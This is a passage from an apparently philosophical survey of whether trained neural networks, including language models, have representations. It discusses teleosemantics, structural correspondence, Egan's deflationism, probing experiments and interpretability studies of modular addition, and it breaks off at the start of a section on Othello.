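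Suppose that during training, the hidden unit in the larger network that reads nouns letter by letter reached 0.83 for every plural noun and for nothing else. The probability of a plural given that value was then 1. Because of this correlation, training strengthened the unit's connection to *are*, and the unit acquired the function of indicating plurals. When *lens* later drives the unit to 0.83, the unit no longer carries the information that the noun is plural, but it still has that function, so it misrepresents *lens* as plural.

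But if every plural noun in training ended in *s*, and no singular noun did, the probability that the noun ended in *s* was also 1. Perhaps the unit acquired the function of indicating that ending, or of indicating "plural noun or *lens*". In either case, its response to *lens* is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this difficulty Fodor's disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why a state's content excludes some of the things that can cause it.

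Ramsey separately objects that a gun's firing pin also meets Dretske's conditions. It reliably responds to the trigger, and that is why it is in the gun. A pin that slips and fires the gun has malfunctioned, but it hasn't misrepresented the trigger as having been pulled. So a theory can allow for failure without showing that the failure is a misrepresentation.

### Millikan and the frog

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanism that uses a state, often called its consumer. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small dark shape moves across its field of view, and the frog snaps at whatever is there. The cells respond in the same way to a fly and to a pellet flicked past. But natural selection preserved the snapping mechanism because it caught food, and it can do that only if food is present when the cells fire. On Millikan's theory, the firing therefore represents the presence of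 food, and the signal is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

The signal need not be reliable. Suppose only one snap in ten catches a fly. The probability of food given the signal is then 0.1, far below Dretske's standard, but the signal can still represent food if the occasional success explains why frogs have the mechanism. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, although most never do. Millikan even allows for representations that have never been correct. In Bechtel's example, a detector's alarms represent radiation leaks even though there has never been a leak and every alarm has been false.

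This theory handles the disjunction problem better than a theory based on correlation, because the content "small dark moving thing" doesn't explain why snapping was useful. But Ramsey could still object, because the frog's signal links a stimulus to one kind of response, and we could describe it as a relay that natural selection has preserved. The theory explains what the signal represents, if anything, more convincingly than it explains why we should call the signal a representation.

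### Maps of mazes

Theories of structural correspondence hold that internal states represent through their relations to one another. Each state corresponds to some external thing, so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The relations among the states can be quite different from those among the things. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected to each other.

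Suppose a rat in a maze can get from A to the food at D either through B or, by a longer route, through C and E. The rat's brain has strong connections between the cells for A and B, and between those for B and D. By following these connections while the rat is still at A, the brain can find the shorter route. If someone then closes the door between B and D, the connection between their cells remains, so the rat sets off towards B and gets stuck. It fails because its map of the maze is wrong.

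Ramsey would count such a map as an internal model. But correspondence alone isn't enough for representation, because unrelated things can match, like the ring of hues and the clock face. Correspondence also works in both directions, but a town does not represent its map. Correspondence alone also can't account for error. If the rat's cells represented whatever they matched, they would be an accurate map of some other maze, one with an open door, rather than a mistaken map of this one.

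For these reasons, most defenders of the theory require the system to use the correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into two parts. The first, causal sensitivity, is that the internal relations must affect later processing. In Shea's example, slight differences in hue between a brain's neurons might match some pattern in the world, but no process in the brain responds to hue. The second, success relevance, is that the system's success must depend on how well the internal relations match the external ones. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, its success in catching flies does not depend on their match with the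 asteroids.

### Shea's combination

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses task functions to define success. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning across a range of circumstances, and if either a designer intended it or one of three processes stabilised the system's tendency to produce it. These processes are natural selection, learning from feedback and, in an organism, the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival. Shea then sets designers aside, because a function that depends on someone's intentions can't explain where content originally comes from.

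On his theory, a state represents something when its relation to that thing helps explain how the system performs a task function. The relation can be a correlation, as Dretske proposed, or a structural correspondence. The rat reaches the food from many starting points, and getting food has reinforced its behaviour, so reaching the food is a task function. The match between its place cells and the maze explains how it succeeds, and the mismatch at the closed door explains how it fails.

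This is a better answer to Ramsey than Dretske's. A firing pin has only the function its designers gave it, and it has only one way of performing it. There is no variety of routes and starting points for content to explain. Shea also offers a way of dealing with *lens*. Flies stabilised the frog's snapping because they were food, not because they were small and dark. Similarly, the writers of the training sentences used *are* because their nouns were plural, not because the nouns ended in *s*. If this fact about the writers is part of why training stabilised the network's choice of verb, the hidden unit represents plurality and is wrong about *lens*. (Egan, by contrast, denies that any such relation determines content.)

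### Can training supply a function?

Theories that derive content from functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection for language models to meet the requirements of these theories. Shea's definitions seem to support this. He restricts survival as a source of functions to organisms, but does not restrict learning from feedback in this way. He also lets near misses count as feedback, which fits a network whose loss falls gradually as it assigns the right word a higher probability.

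Gradient descent seems close enough to what Shea means by stabilisation, even if it isn't much like evolution. Natural selection preserves variants that have already succeeded, whereas gradient descent calculates which change to the weights would reduce the error and then makes that change. One could object that this doesn't select anything, but past success still helps to explain why the weights stay as they are. In the eight-sentence network, the first correction to the weight into *are* was 0.09. By the end of training, the same rule would change it by only about 0.02, because the network already gives the right verb a probability of 0.98.

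Another objection is that engineers choose what counts as an error, so the network's functions, like those of Watt's governor, depend on its designers' intentions. However, engineers choose only the target, and nobody decided what the hidden unit would respond to. Shea also holds that we can explain a learned behaviour by the rewards that reinforced it without first explaining why they were rewarding. People learn to press the right key for money, and a rat will learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain directly, even though this does it no good. In both cases the learner acquires new task functions. It would be odd to deny that a network can do the same simply because someone else arranged the feedback.

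The dependence on history is harder to accept. Philosophers discuss it through Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. Since Swampman has no history, classical teleosemantics implies that none of his states represent anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* credits Shea with softening this result by relaxing the evolutionary requirements. In his theory, recent learning can supply functions, so Swampman could start to acquire them soon after his creation. But a network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained network would still represent nothing at first, although it would give exactly the same answers. No experiment on its activations could reveal the difference. (An ordinary copy of a trained network isn't like this, since people copy the weights because of what training has done to them.)

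*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents within a system that already uses its states in an organised way, so it can't explain how such a system first arises. Neural network training is an example. It starts from random weights and develops the hidden states at the same time as the later layers that use them, so there may be no particular step at which the first representation appears. This is a reason to doubt that teleosemantics explains the origin of representation, but not to doubt that a fully trained network has representations.

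### Networks trained only on text

If training does supply functions, they depend on what the feedback was about, which for a network trained only on text was words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry by imagining two people on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it seems to have no way of connecting the signals with coconuts.

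One response is that a language model's internal states might correspond in structure to the world. Language models do contain such correspondences. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between activations for colour words partly matched the similarities between the colours. But Williams points out that similar colours may have names that occur in similar contexts. The model could be using the match with word statistics, and the match with colours would then be a side effect.

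Williams's test for causal sensitivity is whether later processing uses relations between activations. In a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, language models named capitals by adding a vector to their activations. The researchers extracted the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. With "China", the result was "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases and often only made the right answer more likely, so the mechanism is more complicated than this. The design of transformers also makes it plausible that they use relations between activations. Mallory points out in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads directly compute how vectors relate to one another, whereas a recurrent network has no operation that does this.

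Success relevance is the harder requirement for a network that processes only text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people don't hear about it and still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the next word. According to Williams, its training history determines which task it has. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, rewards probable words whether or not the resulting statements are true. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences and rewards the model accordingly. If people prefer answers because they are true, truth helps to stabilise the model's behaviour.

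Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also argue that human feedback can connect a model's states to the world, although they don't claim that the model then understands anything. They add that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection. However, this feedback gives a model the function of producing true answers only to the extent that the human judges' preferences depend on the truth. Judges who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", and judges who liked flattery would reward flattery.

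A model with only pre-training could still represent the world, because an accurate map might help it predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a likely mistake. Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model works this way. Texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics. If the model relies on a map of the real capitals, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second at some layer. Performance means how well the model predicts text if it has only pre-training, and how often its answers are true if it was trained on human feedback.

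Yida Chen and colleagues did something close to this. They used probes to find directions corresponding to latitude and longitude in the activations of two pre-trained models. Pushing a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the models' answers depend on those directions. But Williams notes that the researchers scored the answers for truth, which is the wrong measure for models trained only to predict text. The researchers also didn't test the rival explanation by adjusting the activations to match which words occur together.

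## Deflationism: real mechanisms, content as the theorist's gloss

A researcher could report the results of Williams's proposed experiment without saying that any activation is about Canberra. She would only need to say which activations she changed and how the model's answers changed with them. Some philosophers think a science of the mind needs only this kind of description.

### Stich's syntactic theory

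Stephen Stich defended this idea in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Fodor had held that mental processes respond only to the syntax of representations. If so, Stich argued in his syntactic theory of mind, psychologists can state their laws in terms of syntax and leave content out.

Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, repeats his original instructions for building such a theory. The theorist does three things:

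1. She defines a set of formal objects, such as formulas in a logical notation.
2. She proposes that each person has inner states that map onto these formulas. The mapping may differ from brain to brain.
3. She states the laws that govern the inner states as relations between the formulas.

One law might be that people with belief states mapped to "if P then Q" and to "P" tend to acquire one mapped to "Q". The law holds whatever P is about, and the theory assigns no content to P. The formulas aren't visible in the brain, so Stich counts two brain states as having the same syntactic form if they have roughly the same causal links with stimuli, behaviour and other inner states.

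Stich's reasons for dropping content include the case of Mrs T, which he retells in *Replies to Critics*. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory, and shortly before her death she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated, but couldn't say whether assassinated people die or whether she was dead herself. Stich thinks we would no longer credit her with the belief that McKinley was assassinated, because we ascribe beliefs partly by how similar a person's other beliefs are to ours. A standard that varies with the observer seemed to him a poor basis for scientific laws.

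But Mrs T's state has also lost most of its links with other states, and on Stich's definition those links help determine its syntactic form. Its form should then be about as hard to identify as its content. Aydede (1993) makes a related charge in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, that the syntactic theory has exactly the same structure as a theory that defines content by causal role.

The main objection is that a purely syntactic psychology would miss generalisations about content. In an example from Stich, a trusted friend tells both him and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room, and both believe it. Many sights and sounds would give Stich this belief but not Keller, so their states differ in syntactic form. Stich concludes that grouping states by content is too crude for science. But a critic can reply that if both of them dislike cats, both will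 probably leave the room. One law about people who believe that a cat is present covers them both, while the syntactic theory needs a separate law for each.

Stich later conceded much of this. He had assumed that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theories, but it hadn't. Research on biases in judgement, and on how children come to understand other minds, seems to rely on beliefs and desires with their ordinary contents. He also thought that his theory, like Fodor's, was a poor fit for neural networks.

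### Egan's three claims

Frances Egan agrees with Stich that content does not belong in the core of a computational theory, but thinks he overlooked what it is for. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) defends three claims, which Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, summarises:

1. Treating a state as a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
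2. Content is not an essential property of a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always ascribe content for some practical purpose.

Millikan's frog illustrates all three. Egan accepts that the firing of the frog's retinal cells is really related to flies, to food and to small dark moving things, but denies that any of these relations determines a single content. Theorists with different interests can assign different contents without being mistaken about the frog. One interested in the frog's place in its environment might say that the firing means *fly*, one explaining how frogs survive might prefer *food*, and one studying how the mechanism works might prefer *small dark moving thing*.

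Theorists still cannot ascribe whatever content they like. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan gives the example of a system whose states supposedly represent stock prices. The ascription would be unjustified unless the states actually tracked those prices.

### What an adding device represents

Egan separates two kinds of content, mathematical and cognitive. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is always the sum of its two input voltages. If we map each voltage to the number of volts, then inputs of 2 and 3 produce an output of 5, and the device computes addition. Its states have mathematical content because they stand for the numbers added and their sum. The same numbers might be prices in a shop or passengers' weights in a lift, and this everyday, task-specific content is cognitive content.

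Mathematical content is a compact way of describing how the device's causes and effects are organised. Egan sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent particular mathematical objects. The circuit supports this view, because we can also map each voltage *v* to 2 raised to the power *v*. The same inputs then stand for 4 and 8, the output stands for 32, and the device multiplies, on the same principle as a slide rule. Both descriptions fit the voltages, so even the choice of mathematical function depends partly on what we want to explain.

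A mathematical description can also apply to very different tasks, because it doesn't specify what its quantities stand for. One theory of reaching, by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, holds that the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the cup at (40, 60), in centimetres, the hand has to move by (30, 40). Egan points out that a sailor can find the course to a buried treasure by the same subtraction, using the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port.

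### Edges on one planet, shadows on another

David Marr's theory of early vision includes a filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, that helps find the edges of objects. It smooths the pattern of light on the retina and then calculates where the brightness changes most sharply. A simple version works on a single row of brightness values. It first smooths the row by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Then, for each smoothed value, it adds the two neighbours and subtracts twice the value itself.

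| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After smoothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The output changes sign between positions 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing.

The calculation would be the same if the numbers were sound levels, and Egan thinks it plausible that each of the senses contains a filter of this type. To explain how the filter helps people see, a theorist has to add facts about the environment. In ordinary light, sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales of smoothing usually come from a physical boundary or a change in surface or lighting. Egan counts such facts as part of "the theory proper", along with the function, the procedure for computing it and the states involved, and she thinks these together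 explain why the filter works. The statement that a state represents an edge belongs to a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the original question of how people see their surroundings.

To show that content can vary while the mechanism stays the same, Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, which computes how far away things are. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate vary with shadows, and following shadows helps creatures there find their way around. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author invents the word "edgedow" to cover edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers wanted to know how they see edges, which the book now explains only in an appendix. The same account of the mechanism was correct on both planets, and only the gloss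 had to suit its readers.

The story shows that authors choose their descriptions to suit an audience, which realists can accept. They would add that evolution gave Visua the function of following edges and its duplicate the function of following shadows, whatever word the textbook uses. So Egan also needs the frog argument, which says that such functions don't single out one content.

### Four accounts of a misstep

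Egan's view is easy to confuse with three others. Suppose a woman walking at dusk mistakes a shadow on the path for a step and lifts her foot. Her visual system enters the state that edges normally produce.

Eliminativists about all representations accept that this state made her lift her foot, but deny that it represented anything. Fictionalists agree that "the state represents a step" is false, but keep it as a useful fiction. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) compares this to the way physicists describe subatomic particles as tiny planets.

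Daniel Dennett starts from the whole person. To take what he calls the intentional stance towards something is to assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict its behaviour from that. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that beliefs are real because this strategy picks out real patterns in behaviour. A pattern is real, roughly, if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. For example, we can describe a thousand digits as "0 and 1 alternating, with these five exceptions". The woman believes there is a step because that belief fits such a pattern in her behaviour. She lifts her foot, feels for the ground and might warn a companion. For Dennett, she can believe this without having a separate state in her head that means *there is a step*.

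| View | Did an inner state represent a step? |
|---|---|
| Eliminativism about all representations | No, and scientists should stop talking that way |
| Fictionalism | No, but it is useful to pretend so |
| Dennett | Perhaps not, but she did believe there was a step |
| Egan | Yes, relative to a gloss that explains how people see steps |

Egan rejects fictionalism because fictional objects can't cause anything, whereas the states she calls representations do. She distinguishes her view from Dennett's by insisting that these states have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. Her reply to fictionalism is less effective against someone who accepts the states and treats only their contents as fictions. That person agrees with Egan about everything that happens in the woman's head and disagrees only over whether "it represents a step" is a useful falsehood or a correct statement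 within a gloss.

It is also open to dispute how much Egan's view differs from eliminativism. In a passage from the book that Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan grants that eliminativists such as Stich are right in a sense, since representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation. Chirimuuta objects that scientists seeking such explanations look only for causes, so it is no discovery that their theories contain no content. The objection is fair, since a complete physical description of a banknote also leaves out its value, yet the note still has value. In *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan answers that nobody has to choose between science and everyday talk of beliefs. Such talk helps people predict one another and hold one another to standards of rationality, and it was never an early version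 of Fodor's theory.

### Finding a state without its content

Egan's view requires researchers to be able to identify internal states without saying what they represent. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that neuroscientists can do this. Neuroscientists usually begin with a feature of the experiment, such as the appearance of a stimulus, and look for brain activity that varies with it. They provisionally take the activity to represent that feature, and then revise their ideas about both. For example, they may decide that the timing of a cell's signals matters rather than their rate, or that the relevant unit is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important to this process to count as a gloss.

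In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that her critics have confused content with the evidence for it. A correlation between brain activity and a stimulus is an objective fact and belongs in the theory, but calling the stimulus the content of that activity is a further step. A content provisionally assigned to a state can also be a useful placeholder while researchers look for the mechanism, but the state doesn't need to have that content just because it helped in the search.

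The reply is convincing about the finished theory. Someone could find a leak in a pipe by imagining where water would "want" to go, and the leak would be real even though water doesn't want anything. But the reply succeeds only if researchers can eventually describe the state by its causes and effects alone. If two teams with different ideas about content kept dividing the same brain activity into different states, and neither division explained the behaviour better, the states would depend on the theorist's interests. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to accept that dependence or become a realist about content.

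Egan makes a similar demand of Bayesian models. Such a model may describe the visual system as estimating an object's shape from uncertain evidence. The philosopher Michael Rescorla takes this to show that the science classifies mental states by what they represent. Egan replies that the models don't yet specify which internal states carry out the calculation, so there is nothing in them to assign content to.

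### Does content explain success and error?

One of Orlandi's objections to Egan's book is that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Some contents are clearly wrong, given how the toad's mechanism works and where toads live. Egan can agree, as her example of stock prices shows. They disagree about the few contents that remain once the facts have excluded the rest. Orlandi thinks there can still be a fact about which is correct, while Egan thinks we can choose among them only relative to a purpose.

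Orlandi also thinks that Egan's second claim assumes what it should prove. Even if the eye and the ear contain filters that compute the same function, their states may belong to different kinds because they have different jobs. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter because air pressure falls with height. But pressure also falls before a storm. If it drops by 12 hectopascals near sea level, the instrument reads about 100 metres too high as an altimeter but still gives the correct pressure. The needle's position is right or wrong only relative to a use. People decide how to use a barometer. To settle what a toad's internal states are for, realists such as Millikan and Shea appeal to evolution or learning, whereas Egan appeals to the capacity that a theorist is trying to explain.

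Critics also doubt that a gloss can explain why an animal succeeds or fails. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if content explains nothing, there is no longer a good reason to posit representations. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* also defends the explanatory role of content against Egan. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism.

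Egan answers that the theory proper already explains both success and failure. The woman at dusk lifted her foot because a shadow caused a jump in brightness, her visual filter marked the jump, and later processes responded as they would to a step. Saying that she misrepresented the shadow adds no further cause. Egan denies that content causally explains anything, and holds that it only summarises some of a state's causes or effects in a form that suits the question being asked.

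A realist could reply that the summary explains something the causal account leaves out. Painted lines, shadows and distorted rooms all mislead the visual system, and "it represents an edge where there is none" describes all of these cases. But Egan can group the same cases by saying that the normal correlation between sharp changes in brightness and edges has failed. They then disagree about whether one correlation counts as normal for a reason independent of the theorist's question. A frog that snaps only at pellets will starve, whatever anyone is trying to explain. Egan can accept this and still deny that starvation determines whether the frog's signal meant *fly* or *food*. According to Shea, Egan has argued that his theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves content with nothing to explain.

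Egan extends her account to ordinary beliefs by comparing them with temperatures. We use numbers to describe how hot something is, but the heat isn't made of numbers. Similarly, we use a sentence to pick out a person's belief without implying that the belief has the structure of a sentence. Orlandi replies that the choice of a temperature scale is arbitrary in a way that the choice of a belief is not. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, and a realist will ask why the sentence "it is raining" is so useful for predicting what that person does.

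Egan says that a person's belief about water and their duplicate's belief about a different liquid on Twin Earth can be the same inner state under two descriptions, just as 212 °F and 100 °C are the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two liquids really are different. But Egan is comparing the inner states, not the liquids, so the objection doesn't refute her comparison. The comparison does commit her to classifying inner states without reference to the environment, which many realists reject.

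### Chomsky's representations

Linguists often describe speakers as having representations of noun phrases or speech sounds. Noam Chomsky denies that such representations need to be *of* anything. Egan traces the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, for whom a unicorn picture is a recognisable type of picture even though there are no unicorns. Chomsky likewise treats a "noun-phrase representation" as a type of mental structure, which one can identify by its role in processing. He compares such structures to the image of a rotating cube, which may come from a real cube, a series of flashes or direct stimulation of the retina.

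Georges Rey thinks that Chomsky's linguistics needs more than this. Sound waves don't contain noun phrases, but a listener's mind treats the sounds as evidence of them. On Rey's view, the listener's mental states have contents even if nothing in the world matches them, just as people can think about Zeus. John Collins replies that linguists describe structures that the mind builds, and that these structures don't also have to stand for anything. Egan cites Collins for the view that Chomsky was never a representationalist, even though Chomsky titled a book *Rules and Representations*.

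Suppose a speaker says *the sun's rays meet* and a listener hears *the sons raise meat*, which sounds the same. Rey can say that the listener's mind has misrepresented what the speaker said. Collins can answer that the listener has built a well-formed English structure, and that the mistake is one of communication, not grammar. Both answers seem reasonable, because a theory of grammar only has to explain which structures the mind can build, while a theory of understanding also has to explain how listeners recover the structure the speaker intended.

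Egan doesn't fully agree with either. She objects that Chomsky uses "representation" too broadly, since intelligent systems have many states between input and output. She also thinks he needs some notion of content, because the ability to understand speech is an ability to get something right. But she agrees with him that this standard of correctness comes from our interest in the ability rather than from the theory of the mechanism.

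### What stays objective in a trained network

A deflationist can regard much about a trained network as objective. In the eight-sentence network, the arithmetic, the hidden unit's activation after each noun, and the effect of holding the unit at zero don't depend on anyone's purpose.

It may be safer to say that an artificial neural network computes a particular mathematical function than to say that a brain does. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff argues that neural activity doesn't literally carry out the functions that neuroscientists ascribe to it, and Egan asks whether artificial systems are any different. A network running on a computer does carry out its arithmetic, apart from rounding. But saying that a large network checks whether a noun is plural is a much bolder claim, and it can be an idealisation in Kirchhoff's sense.

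Mace and Roskies's worry also applies to large networks. Any weighted combination of activations is as real as any other, so a researcher looking for a meaningful one usually starts with a property such as grammatical number. Once she finds one, however, she can describe its weights, what raises or lowers it, and what happens when she changes it without using the word "plural". Egan's reply holds if those effects are stable, but if they vary with the property she was looking for, the combination may be partly a product of her search.

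The investigator's purpose helps determine the label, but some labels are bad whatever the purpose. Suppose that in the larger network that reads nouns letter by letter, *lens* drives the hidden unit to 0.83 and *children* drives it to −0.83. The unit is responding to the final *s*, so it isn't a plural detector, even for an investigator interested in grammar.

Suppose instead that *children* and every other plural drive the unit to 0.83, and so does *lens*, but no other singular noun does. Two labels fit the unit. Someone assessing the network's grammar will say that the unit represents plurality and is wrong about *lens*. Someone who wants to predict the unit's next activation will do better with "plural, or *lens*", and will find no error in the unit. They can agree that *the lens are* is bad English, and they can agree about every activation and the effects of changing it. Egan holds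 that no further fact about the unit could show that only one label is right. A realist would look for such a fact in the network's training.

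## Testing trained networks for representations

Experimenters can learn a lot about a network's states before anyone agrees on what to call them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each of three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept into an experiment on language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, and makes them relative to a task the experimenter chooses.

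### Probing, removing and correcting

To test the first condition for grammatical number, a researcher records a network's activations for many sentences, trains a probe to predict whether each subject is singular or plural, and tries the probe on new sentences. The probe's average loss puts a lower limit on the information in the activations:

$$\text{information} \;\geq\; \text{uncertainty without the activations} - \text{loss of the probe}$$

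If half the subjects are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number is 1 bit. If a probe predicts number with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

A powerful probe can do well for the wrong reason, though. Activations usually reveal which words the sentence contains, so the probe might just memorise which nouns are plural. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this with a control task. They gave every word a random label and trained a probe of the same design to predict the labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On one layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and did 26 points worse on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer was just as accurate on parts of speech but only about 4.5 points worse on the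 control task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

A probe that passes this check still doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, experimenters remove the information about number from the activations and leave everything else unchanged. If the network was using that information, it should get worse specifically at choosing between singular and plural verbs. For example, a model might give *is* a probability of 99% and *are* 1% after *the man with the children*. Without information about number, the two probabilities should be about equal. If the model switched to *was* instead, the experiment must have damaged something else. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Karim Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about number impaired agreement.

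It is hard to change only the information about grammatical number. The same activations may also carry information about which noun goes with the verb, and damaging that would also produce wrong verbs. Harding suggests monitoring other properties with further probes and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size, but nobody can monitor every property. The experimenter also has to guess how the later layers use the activations. Removing everything a linear probe can detect achieves little if those layers extract number in some other way, so an edit that has no effect is only weak evidence that the network does not use number.

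The third test checks whether a wrong classification inside the network causes its mistakes. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence *John danced waltzes across the room*, and a researcher suspects that one of its states marks *waltzes* as a verb. She can shift the activations until her probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the wrong classification probably caused the mistake. She can also try to induce an error by shifting the activations for a singular subject towards the plural and checking whether a plural verb follows.

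Such experiments show that a state can have effects that would suit a different input, but they do not show why this makes the state wrong. Lowering the hidden unit to −0.83 after *lens* makes the network produce *is*, which is better English, but this corrects a misrepresentation only if the unit's content is "plural" rather than "plural, or *lens*". Millière and Buckner therefore hold that the test is informative only once a theory of content supplies a standard of correctness. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third condition because it holds that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects that Harding's account is relative to a task, which it considers reasonable for engineering but not for a general account of representation.

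### Addition on a circle

If a network is small enough, researchers can work out its whole method from the weights instead of searching for a particular property. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It adds whole numbers modulo 113, meaning the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

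The network treats numbers as angles. If we divide a circle into 113 equal steps of about 3.19°, the number 100 lies at 318.6° and 20 at 63.7°. Together they make 382.3°, a full turn plus 22.3°, and 22.3° is the position of 7. The network encodes each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them as in the school formula

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 100 and 20 this is 0.750 × 0.443 − (−0.662 × 0.897), or about 0.93, which is the cosine of 22.3°. A matching formula gives the sine.

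The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On one circle, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and its neighbour 8 scores 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 steps round one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps round the others. If the scores from all five are added with equal weight, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

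Several kinds of evidence support this account. The network encodes its inputs almost entirely as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and products of these closely match the activity of most of its hidden units. Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 possible frequencies from the network's output, one at a time. The loss got worse only when they removed one of the five frequencies in the account.

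The network memorised its training sums before it used this method. It began to get new sums right only much later, a delayed change known as grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that the internal complexity of such networks rises while they memorise and falls just as they begin to generalise. One would expect this if a short method replaced a long list of memorised answers.

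Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that similar networks can reach the same answers by another algorithm. They named the method above the clock and the alternative the pizza. A pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method works badly when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a circle of 113 steps, 3 + 4 and 100 + 20 both equal 7, but the midpoint for the first sum lies almost at the edge and the midpoint for the second is only 61% of the way out. A pizza network with this circle alone would give the answer 7 a lower score for the second sum, whereas a clock network would give it the same score for both. Networks whose attention could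 weight the two numbers differently tended to use the clock, networks with uniform attention used the pizza, and some networks ran both.

Quine asked what could make one of two equivalent grammars the speaker's own. For these two networks, the same question has an answer. Both fit the rule for addition modulo 113, so their answers can't distinguish them, but their weights and their confidence in those answers show that each embodies a different procedure. How many rules there are still depends on the level of description. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even if they are right, the networks still differ at a lower level, where only one of them takes midpoints.

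### A board that nobody showed the network

Unlike addition modulo 113, a game of Othello takes place in a small world, a board of 64 squares on which players take turns placing discs. Each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line, and the legal moves depend on who owns each disc. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games. The lists named the squares in order of play but did not include the board or the rules. The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

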